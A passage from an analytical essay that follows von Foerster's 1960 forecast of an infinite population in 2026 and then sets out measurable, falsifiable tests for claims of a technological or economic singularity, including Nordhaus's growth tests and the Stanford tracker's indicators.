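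"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also gives an equation for the time the population needs to grow p-fold, which is (1 − p^(−1/k)) times the time left. With p = 2 and k = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 0.503, so each doubling takes about half the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the next doubling was due in about 1993, the second in 2010, and the third before the end of 2018.

Von Foerster did not expect any of this to happen. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to a real danger. He and his colleagues thought technology would keep feeding everyone, so their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They recommended a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population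 steady, which in 1960 would have required cutting the birth rate by about half. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never revealed the trick. Von Foerster defended the mathematics so earnestly that he wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that its author was joking.

### What Charlemagne could have known

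According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the equation and the evidence available in his time to predict the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. If Charlemagne had made his calculation in 800 and Elizabeth in 1600, each would have been wrong by about a quarter of the time left until 2026.

The rulers could not have found a singularity date if population growth were exponential, because an exponential equation contains no such date. If they had mistaken exponential growth for hyperbolic growth, each would have predicted an infinite population one doubling time after their own day. So if the paper's claim is right, population is an exception to the critics' argument that every generation gets its own singularity.

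The rule for a simple hyperbola gives a rough test of the claim. Under this rule, the singularity's date is the year the latest doubling ended plus the length of that doubling. The table applies the rule to Johansen and Sornette's population milestones and to the eight billion reached in 2022.

| Doubling | Period | Years taken | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 billion | Year 0 to about 1600 | 1,600 | 3200 |
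| 1 to 2 billion | 1804 to 1927 | 123 | 2050 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 1927 to 1974 | 47 | 2021 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 1960 to 1999 | 39 | 2038 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 1974 to 2022 | 48 | 2070 |

On these figures, Elizabeth would have missed the date by more than a thousand years. The 1960 formula gives only 95 million people for the year 0, less than a third of the 300 million in the table. With so few people at the start, growth up to 1600 looks much faster and the singularity much closer. The claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth depends on estimates of ancient population that later researchers have raised. Neither ruler had any estimate of world population.

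*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, a much more detailed study by the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), supports the same conclusion. He fitted curves to population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the population at first grew exponentially, roughly tripling every three thousand years. After about 3000 BC it grew faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in AD 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and only from then on did the population follow a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the present century. Of the three rulers, only Napoleon lived late enough to have data from that hyperbola.

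Other observers would instead have overestimated population growth. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall imagines someone in 200 BC extrapolating the population trend from the Neolithic, when farming began. That person would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

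The past was therefore less regular than the 1960 paper suggests. The growth rate rose over thousands of years, which no single exponential can reproduce. But it rose in stages, and an observer could not have predicted from the curve when the next stage would begin.

### How the forecast did after 1960

The next table compares the formula at the start of each year with the actual population, rounded to the nearest 0.1 billion.

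| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.5 | about right |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 25 times too high |

The formula did well for three decades, as the policy researcher Roger Pielke also concludes in *Doomsday Friday* (2026). Demographers and mathematicians had written to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and Birchenall finds that the hyperbola consistently beat them. In 1990, someone choosing a forecasting method by its record might well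 have chosen this formula, although it was about to fail completely.

The record looked so good partly because the population was already above the curve in 1960. It moved further above it over the next fourteen years, so the curve did not catch up until about 1993. The problem was visible earlier in the growth rate, which can be calculated from the same milestones.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year in the formula |
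|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The formula required the population growth rate to keep rising, but by 1987 it had been falling for years. Sources disagree about when it peaked. Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1 percent in 1970, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives 2.3 percent in 1963. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen also places the peak in the early 1960s and says nobody knew it at the time. Cohen thinks von Foerster described the trend correctly, but on Cohen's dating it ended within a few years of von Foerster's paper.

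Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Pielke attributes this to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is about the drop the "peoplo-stat" was supposed to achieve, and it happened mostly without one. The population is still growing because people live longer and many of them are of childbearing age.

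Even if people had wanted as many children as possible, the hyperbola would have failed well before 2026. If the world's population cannot double in less than twenty years, which would take growth of about 3.5 percent a year, the formula fails from 1987 onwards because it requires faster doubling than that. The actual growth rate never came near this limit. It peaked at little more than 2 percent and fell when families changed their behaviour, a change no one could have predicted from two thousand years of population totals.

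The margin of error on the date extends to 2032, but the forecast fails even with the later date. If we move the singularity to 2032 and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, it still gives 33 billion people for 13 November 2026, four times the real number. The margin covers errors in fitting the curve to the data and assumes that the population keeps following the curve.

### Later dates for the same singularity

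Two later studies kept the idea of a population singularity but changed its date. Using data up to the end of the 1990s, Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. A plain power law gave them 2078, but they found such fits unreliable because very different dates matched the data almost equally well. They therefore added to the curve waves whose crests come closer together by a constant ratio as the singularity approaches, which reduced the typical error about fourfold. To test how stable the date was, they fitted the new curve to eight versions of the data, dropping a few of the earliest or latest points each time. All but the version that stopped in 1970 gave dates within ten years of 2052.

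Adding waves improves the fit to almost any short series of numbers, so the smaller error is weak evidence that the waves are real. The ten-year margin has the same weakness as von Foerster's, since it only measures how much the date varies if the form of the curve is assumed to be right. Johansen and Sornette got a similar date, 2053, from the Dow Jones share index. That fit implied that the index would be between 36,000 and 40,000 by 2018 to 2020, but it first closed above 36,000 in late 2021.

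They knew that population growth had already slowed, and they saw this as the singularity being rounded off, as friction limits a spinning coin that would otherwise turn ever faster. They note that growth peaked about 80 years before their date, which is only 4 percent of the two thousand years they studied. But 80 years is a human lifetime, and on a hyperbola most of the growth happens in the last few percent of the time. Their reading makes the date hard to refute, because faster growth would confirm the curve and slower growth would count as the expected rounding.

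Yakovenko makes a prediction that is much easier to check, that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. He plots the inverse of the population, 1/N, which falls to zero in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. He therefore replaces the time left, t₀ − t, with √((t₀ − t)² + τ²), which is almost the same when the singularity is far off. Because this never falls below τ, which he estimates at 32 years, the population peaks instead of becoming infinite.

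Yakovenko attributes the bend to the length of a human life. On a hyperbola, the characteristic time of growth, in which a population growing at its current rate would multiply by about 2.7, equals the time left before the singularity, so 300 years before the date it is 300 years. He argues that this time cannot shrink far below a human lifetime, and on his modified curve it never falls below 64 years. This is a plausible reason for hyperbolic growth to end around now, but it is much less clear why the population should then fall.

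The predicted fall comes from the formula, which is symmetrical about 2030, so the population in 2062 has to be 5.8 billion, the same as in 1998. To reach that from the peak, it would have to shrink by an average of 1.1 percent a year for 32 years. Japan, one of the fastest-ageing countries, is losing 0.77 percent of its population a year, according to the figure Birchenall uses. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and its estimate for 2026, 8.3 billion, is already above Yakovenko's maximum. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower, and he says that a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings, though it would change the date.

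Yakovenko's 2030 does little to confirm von Foerster's 2026, even though it draws on 65 more years of data. The modified curve always runs below the hyperbola it replaces, so it can match the recent figures only if the hyperbola runs above them. Yakovenko acknowledges that this requirement makes the singularity year relatively early. The data up to 2000 also fit 2040 and 2050 reasonably well.

The physicist Sergei Kapitza had removed the infinity differently, by applying a similar correction to the speed of growth instead of the population. In his curve, the speed peaks at the singular date and the population levels off afterwards. Yakovenko rejects this curve because the actual speed peaked decades before 2030. Both proposed curves match the hyperbola closely in the distant past, but one leads to a plateau and the other to a steep decline, so the hyperbola gives little indication of how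 the growth will end.

### Whether machines could restart the acceleration

The missed date refutes the forecast that population would stay on the curve, but not von Foerster's idea that more people bring faster progress. Economists have since developed that idea into a theory of long-run growth. Johansen and Sornette summarise Michael Kremer's 1993 model as an argument in three parts.

1. Output per person stays at subsistence level, because any extra food supports extra people. Better technology therefore means a larger population.
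2. Each person has some chance of inventing something, and new inventions build on old ones. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the population.
3. Together these make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size, so its speed of growth is proportional to N². The result is a simple hyperbola.

Kremer compared this with estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population. He also had evidence that does not depend on the shape of a curve. After rising seas cut the continents off from one another, technology should have advanced fastest where the most people lived, and it did advance furthest in Eurasia and Africa, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

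The model's assumption that higher output leads to a larger population stopped being true when richer families began to have fewer children. On this account, growth in technology and output had been speeding up because population growth was, and it stopped speeding up when that link broke. The timing fits, since world output has grown roughly exponentially since about 1950. Machines made each worker more productive, but they did not come up with ideas for better machines. If AI systems could do research, more money would again lead to more researchers, as more food once did by supporting more people. Growth could then become hyperbolic again without any change in the birth rate.

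Johansen and Sornette work out what a singularity would require if the population were fixed. In their model, the speed of invention depends on existing knowledge, on capital such as laboratories and machines, and on the number of researchers, each raised to its own power. A singularity occurs if the exponents for knowledge and capital add up to more than 1. If they are 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the sum is 0.7 and there is no singularity. But if machines take over the researchers' work, the exponent for researchers, say 0.5, is added to capital's, and the sum rises to 1.2, above the threshold of 1.

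These numbers are only an illustration, and history since 1960 gives some reason to doubt that the real ones are so favourable. The population has nearly tripled since then, and a growing share of it does research. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of people, as in the simple model, technology should now be advancing almost three times as fast as in 1960. World output shows no such acceleration. New ideas have probably become harder to find, which would slow research by machines as well. The broken link between output and population is therefore only part of the explanation, and restoring it might speed up growth without making it hyperbolic.

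Roodman's 2020 study, in which output collapsed once he added finite resources, also contains a simpler model without them. He fitted a power law to world product since 10,000 BC and added random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. In half of its simulated futures, output becomes infinite by 2047. The shocks improve on von Foerster's method because they allow for centuries of good or bad luck. But the model assumes that growth keeps speeding up as the economy gets larger, and it fits recent decades poorly because growth has been slower than it predicts. A forecaster who relies on the 2047 date has to assume that this slow period is a temporary run of bad luck. Like von Foerster's curve, the model doesn't allow for a lasting change in how people behave, because its shocks only vary growth around a fixed trend.

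## Which definitions of a singularity can be tested

Census data were enough to show that von Foerster's forecast of an infinite population was wrong. Most claims about a singularity are much harder to check. A definition needs four things before people can use it to establish whether a singularity has happened.

1. A quantity that people can measure, such as population or economic output.
2. A level or pattern of growth that the forecaster fixes in advance.
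3. A result that a continuing exponential would not produce. If ordinary growth is enough to satisfy the definition, every generation can expect its own singularity.
4. A date by which the claim could fail.

People use the word "singularity" in conflicting ways, and according to *The technological singularity definition* (2016), this has led to doubts that the term means anything. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) reviews definitions and models that range from conceptual sketches to detailed models of economic growth. One of the meanings it lists is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth begins to slow. Someone who uses the word this way could give the same date as someone who means an intelligence explosion, but expect growth to slow afterward rather than speed up.

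A literal infinity, as in the population equation, meets all four requirements, while the other definitions need more work. We already know that the population won't be infinite on the stated day, so the useful test is whether the data follow the curve in the decades before it.

### Limits on what people can foresee

Vinge defines the singularity as the point where our models must be discarded, but he doesn't say how many have to fail, or how badly. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he says one sign of its approach is that the idea will become commonplace. Popular books could also spread the idea, so this is weak evidence. His dates of 2005 to 2030 apply to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which is easier to check than a general failure of our models.

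People have never been able to predict technology very far ahead. Suppose forecasters can make useful predictions for two doublings. If technology doubles every ten years, their limit is twenty years ahead in both 1800 and 2026, so it moves with the observer, as the knee does. Steady exponential growth would not make this limit shrink. A researcher could test whether the limit has shrunk by collecting old forecasts and measuring how far ahead they beat a simple extrapolation in each period.

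In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil also bases the metaphor on prediction. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which an outside observer can't see, and says that infinity is therefore irrelevant. Density at the horizon is finite, but gravity is too strong for light to escape. He adds that seeing past the historical horizon is difficult rather than impossible, and that people can still make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it. A black hole's horizon has a definite location, but Kurzweil doesn't say how difficult prediction must become to mark the historical one. He ends by agreeing with Kelly that the singularity "is not a discrete event". This fits the definition in his 2005 book, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, of "a future period" of very rapid and deep change. A period can have approximate dates, but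 dating it requires a criterion for when it begins.

In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman claims that humanity has passed the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. He later writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is one smooth curve. This is essentially Kelly's argument, and it undermines the first claim, because a smooth exponential has no point where a takeoff starts. Altman could reply that the takeoff refers to self-improvement rather than the shape of the curve. He writes that AI already helps researchers build better AI, and he regards this as an early form of self-improvement.

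Altman also predicted that systems able to reach novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. These predictions could turn out to be false, but he didn't say how novel the insights must be or which tasks the robots must do. Steady exponential progress could also produce both, so their arrival would not show that a takeoff had started.

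Kelly's own alternative is the hardest to test. In The Technium, he argues that people cannot perceive this kind of transition while they are inside it. If he is right, the fact that nobody notices a singularity today is not evidence against one. He imagines a caveman by a fire who announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new develops, and thinks people will recognise the change only afterwards.

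People may not always notice so late. Friedrich Engels was writing about an industrial revolution in 1845, within a lifetime of its beginning. Kelly's examples of language and writing may be different because both changed how people think, but we have no record of what the first speakers noticed.

Kelly admitted to a reader, apparently in early 2026, that he had conflated a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way of reaching such a transition. Separating the two makes each claim clearer, but it doesn't make the transition testable. Physicists can tell when water is freezing because it gives off heat while its temperature stays constant, and they know the temperature at which to expect this. Neither Kelly nor the reader names a quantity that would behave this way in a society. If the transition could come any day and nobody inside it would notice, no observation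 made today could be evidence against it.

### A threshold and a feedback loop

Kurzweil's 2045 date is much easier to check because it refers to an amount of computing power, though the amount depends on which of his statements one uses. He says the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, which comes to 10³⁵ calculations per second if all human brains together perform 10²⁶. In the 2006 reply, he says that by the 2040s computers will be billions of times more powerful than needed to simulate one brain, or at least 10²⁵ calculations per second. The first figure seems to cover all the machines made in a year and the second a single computer, so they need not conflict. But they are 33 doublings apart, so a tester would have to choose one in advance.

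Either version fails the third requirement. If computing power keeps doubling at a constant rate, it will eventually cross both thresholds without any change in its growth. The test could show in 2045 that Kurzweil was right about hardware, but to show that a singularity had occurred, he would also need to specify what the computing power must do to human life and how to measure that effect.

Good's intelligence explosion differs from an exponential, at least if each generation of machines designs the next one faster. But Good named no measure of intelligence. His forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 failed, though he had called it only probable, and the mechanism could still work later.

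Machines that help design better machines aren't enough evidence of an intelligence explosion. Engineers have used computers to design chips since the 1970s, and over most of that time computing power grew roughly exponentially. A test of Good's idea would have to measure how quickly machines improve as they take over more of the research, and check whether the doubling time falls by more than extra spending can explain.

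### How fast output doubles

The remaining definitions use economic growth and specify the pace in ordinary units of time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called an AI takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. But AI Impacts points out that people rarely say what must happen for a takeoff to be complete, so nobody could time one. The growth-based definitions are meant to solve this problem.

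*Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. It is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive.

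Other definitions set a threshold for annual economic growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports a definition by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who calls AI transformative if it makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. She put the chance of this at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as beginning when the economy's growth rate passes 20 percent a year.

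| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Where the figure is used |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | Recent world growth |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's first interval |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Top of Cotra's range |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's second interval |

An economy with a constant doubling time can never pass any of these tests, because the doubling time itself must fall from decades to years. If an economy always takes 23 years to double, it never doubles within four years, however steep its chart looks. Observers in 1800 and 2026 who applied Christiano's test would therefore both find that neither doubling had happened, although each could have drawn a chart with a knee.

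Christiano's test distinguishes slow takeoff from fast takeoff but doesn't predict that either will occur. If output never doubles within a year, neither occurs, and the question stays open unless someone adds a deadline. The growth thresholds also need a deadline. The next table applies the four requirements to all these definitions.

| Definition | Measurable quantity | Level or pattern fixed in advance | Needs more than a continuing exponential | Date by which it could fail |
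|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity in a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model's date |
| Vinge's limit of prediction | No | No | No | 2030, for superhuman intelligence |
| Kurzweil's event horizon | No | No | No | None |
| Kurzweil's computing threshold | Yes | Yes, once one figure is chosen | No | 2045 |
| Good's self-improvement loop | Not named | No | Yes, if it shortens doublings | 2000, for the first machine |
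| Kelly's change visible only afterwards | No | No | Yes | None |
| Altman's gentle singularity | Partly | No | No | 2026 and 2027, for some abilities |
| Christiano's two doublings | Yes | Yes | Yes | None unless added |
| World growth of 30% a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | None unless added |
| Nordhaus's growth of 20% a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | None unless added |

Some forecasters have given dates. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, posted in January 2026, quotes Elon Musk's forecast that double-digit growth will come within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth is possible within about five years. The first deadline therefore falls no later than mid-2027. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* also fits a simple statistical model to US quarterly growth since late 2020. One quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside the model's 99 percent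 prediction interval, while a quarter at 5 percent would fall inside it and prove little. But the model is based on only about twenty quarters, and an economy can grow very fast for a quarter as it recovers from a war or an epidemic, so a fair test would require the growth to last.

The post also cites a growth forecast from a 2001 essay by Kurzweil. He argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, the limit he attributed to policymakers, and that this limit would keep rising. Between 2002 and 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay.

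### Nordhaus's model of an economic singularity

In an article first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus (2021) asked what would have to be true of an economy for better computers to cause explosive growth. He begins by noting that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, with no comparable change in the economy as a whole. Production also needs labour, energy and materials, and consumers need things that computers can't supply, such as food.

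How much cheap computing helps therefore depends on how easily it can replace these other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25 and computing becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 12.5 percent more of it relative to labour. The quantity rises by more than the price falls, so computing takes a larger share of total costs. If the elasticity is 0.75, firms use only about 7.5 percent more, and computing's share shrinks.

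Suppose that information capital, meaning computers and software, starts with half of all income and then becomes a million times as productive while labour stays fixed. The results from the standard production function depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplies by | Share of income that goes to information capital |
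|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 42,000 | 94% |
| 2 | 250,000 | 99.9% |

With an elasticity below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck. At 0.5, output could at most double, even if computing were free and unlimited. With an elasticity above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. The economy can use its output to build more information capital, so growth becomes self-reinforcing.

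Nordhaus follows this second case to its end.

1. Output depends on labour and on effective capital, which is the amount of capital K multiplied by its productivity A. Labour is constant, and A rises by a fixed percentage h every year.
2. Because the elasticity is above 1, labour's contribution eventually becomes negligible. Output Y is then proportional to A × K.
3. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, therefore rises at the rate h.
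4. The economy saves a fixed fraction s of its output and turns it into new capital, so capital grows at the rate sY/K, if we ignore wear and tear.
5. Output grows at the rate h + sY/K. Since Y/K keeps rising, so does the growth rate, without any limit.

He found this surprising enough to check with a simulation. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth passed 200 percent a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200 percent a year by year 80, although labour's share of income shrank towards zero. The economy accelerated even though technology improved at a constant rate.

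Substitution by consumers has a weaker effect. If people spend a growing share of their money on goods whose production improves quickly, overall growth rises, but only to the growth rate of those goods. Nordhaus counted this as a possible route to a singularity in the 2015 version, but no longer did by 2017. He also found that spending isn't shifting this way. In data on 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

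In Nordhaus's singularity, nothing becomes infinite at any date. If growth has reached 20 percent a year in the final phase of the model, and h is 10 percent, the rate is 37 percent ten years later, 84 percent after twenty years and 211 percent after thirty. Output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's. By Christiano's test, this is a slow takeoff, because the first four-year doubling ends nearly two decades before the first one-year doubling begins.

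The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew the general distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Automating the production of goods can give the first type, as in Nordhaus's model, where A improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. Automating research as well can give the second. If machines produce the ideas, A might rise each year by an amount proportional to K. Since K grows at a rate proportional to A, the result is a power law with an exponent of 2, which is the simple hyperbola.

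Both types would pass the 20 and 30 percent thresholds. A growth threshold is therefore a better test than infinity, because people can see whether the economy has crossed it without knowing which equation it follows. Aghion and his colleagues also show that growth might stay modest even when machines do nearly everything else, if some essential tasks are hard to improve and so take up a growing share of spending.

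### The six tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy approaching this kind of singularity should show and looked for them in US data. These are the results from his 2017 revision.

| Sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour have an elasticity of substitution above 1 | 1.08 for 1948–2014, or 0.66 if technology steadily favours one of them | Ambiguous |
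| Productivity growth rises | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, after a peak in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, but more than a century from 80% | Positive |
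| Hidden gains from computing show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. The share was around 40 percent in 2015, so at the recent pace it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, and that on the two positive tests it is about a century or more away. In the published article he called this conclusion tentative and said the tests could give early warning.

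The first test matters most because the whole mechanism depends on it, but its result is the least clear. Earlier studies that Nordhaus cites put the elasticity anywhere from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate rises above 1 after 1965 under one set of assumptions and stays below 1 under the other. For information equipment, the elasticity was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015, but only 0.7 after 2000. At 0.7, the economy would eventually stop benefiting from cheaper computers, and at 1.6 its growth would explode, so the data are compatible with either outcome.

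The fourth test is doubtful for a different reason. In the last phase of Nordhaus's own model, output per unit of capital rises by 10 percent a year, so the ratio of capital to output falls. If statisticians adjust for improvements in the quality of machines, as they try to do, the ratio rises for a while and then levels off. A slowly falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

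For the sixth test, Nordhaus considered whether the statistics miss the benefits of products such as smartphones. Most such errors would not affect total measured productivity. If an airline uses undervalued software to fill more seats, for example, the gain appears in the airline's own productivity. Only about 2.5 percent of GDP consists of information technology sold directly to consumers, and he assumed that statisticians underestimate its improvement by 10 percentage points a year. He calculated that this would hide 0.025 percentage points of annual productivity growth. But 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent, so the correct figure is 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of all measured productivity growth in 2000–14. That is significant for economists who study the slowdown, but far too small to indicate a singularity.

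Kurzweil relies heavily on such hidden gains. In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, he values the time Americans spend on social media at more than $1 trillion a year, although the companies' advertising revenue was only about $36 billion. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US GDP in 2019. If these benefits built up over fifteen years, they would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is close to the corrected figure for Nordhaus's test. That would raise a growth rate of 2 percent to 2.3 percent.

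In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the paper a good standard for future work but said it was far from the only possible model of an economic singularity. He challenged readers to find another simple model that fits the data better. The negative results are therefore evidence against a singularity driven by the gradual substitution of computers for labour, but much weaker evidence against one that starts in AI research.

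### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a research group on the economics of technology, now updates a set of such tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The researchers dropped the elasticity and the hidden gains because no one regularly estimates them, and the ratio of capital to output because they expect it to fall eventually. They added several other signs, and on 1 July 2026 their twelve indicators had these ratings.

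| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

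The pattern is much the same as in Nordhaus's data. Capital, especially information capital, is taking a larger share, but output and productivity are not growing unusually fast. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. But some indicators have moved. Nordhaus found that information equipment's share of the capital stock was falling, and it has since recovered to a level last seen in the early 2000s. In an earlier edition of its tracker, the Lab still rated interest rates as neutral.

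The ratings depend on how the researchers define normal. They estimate each indicator's trend and usual fluctuations from data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997, and then simulate what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010. A value higher than in 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than in 95 percent counts as strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would still be rated mild or strong by chance. Six have these ratings, but several of them measure the same shift towards software and computers.

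An indicator can also earn a strong rating just by continuing an old trend, as the researchers intend. Both indicators with strong ratings have done so, and the notes on each describe a historical upward trend that shows no sign of abating. By the third requirement, this is poor evidence of a singularity, because the same ratings would result if past trends simply continued. Capital's share of income could also have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, and Nordhaus warned that part of the increase may come from housing or measurement errors. The growth rates of output and productivity are the indicators that would require a break with the past, and they show none so far.

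### Whether the tests would come too late

A critic can object that a singularity would appear in economic statistics last. On Good's account, the decisive events take place in research laboratories, and AI systems might improve greatly before firms use them widely enough to affect national output. Nordhaus's data, which end in 2015, could then look normal until shortly before the break.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to Christiano's test on the grounds that AI could progress gradually while world output jumps. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts small and grows faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until it is nearly large enough to transform the economy.

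How sudden the jump is depends on how fast AI output grows, as a reader calculated in a reply to the post. Suppose AI can do anything people can and its output triples every year. World output first doubles in one year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. The table counts back from that year and assumes that people's output stays constant.

| Years before the first one-year doubling | AI output relative to human output | World growth over the next year |
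|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the four years before the final year, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff would narrowly count as slow under Christiano's test. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Apart from ordinary growth, world output would have grown by about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

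Even in the slower case, AI adds less than one percentage point to world growth five years before output doubles in a year, and economists could easily mistake that for a good year. Growth reaches Nordhaus's 20 percent only two years before the doubling. The example assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, and any task that still needed a person would slow growth. But it shows that normal statistics today are compatible with an explosion within five or six years.

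The objection is therefore strong against Nordhaus's estimate of a century, which assumes that slow trends will stay slow. Extrapolating capital's share along an S-curve instead of a straight line still gives about 90 years to reach 80 percent, and a sudden change in what machines can do would make both extrapolations irrelevant. The objection is much weaker against the thresholds themselves, because someone who expects a singularity by a given year can still bet on 20 or 30 percent growth by that year, even if the statistics give little warning.

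One of the two ways researchers can look for earlier signs is to watch prices that reflect expectations. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so lenders should demand higher interest, which is why the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks real interest rates. But investors would have to see the change coming, and rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

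The other is to measure what AI could do instead of what it contributes to output. In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson defines the speed of a takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. Because the weights are fixed, new kinds of work can't change the endpoint. This measure could show a takeoff before firms had reorganised around AI, but someone has to judge whether a system could readily do a job that nobody has yet given it.

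## Whether measurements of AI progress show a bend or a singularity

Researchers have measurements of AI models going back to 2019, long enough to look for a singularity in the models' abilities themselves. Such a measurement can grow in one of three ways.

| Pattern | First six doublings, in months | Shape on a logarithmic plot | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | One straight line | Never |
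| One change of pace | 7, 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 | Two straight lines that meet at a bend | Never |
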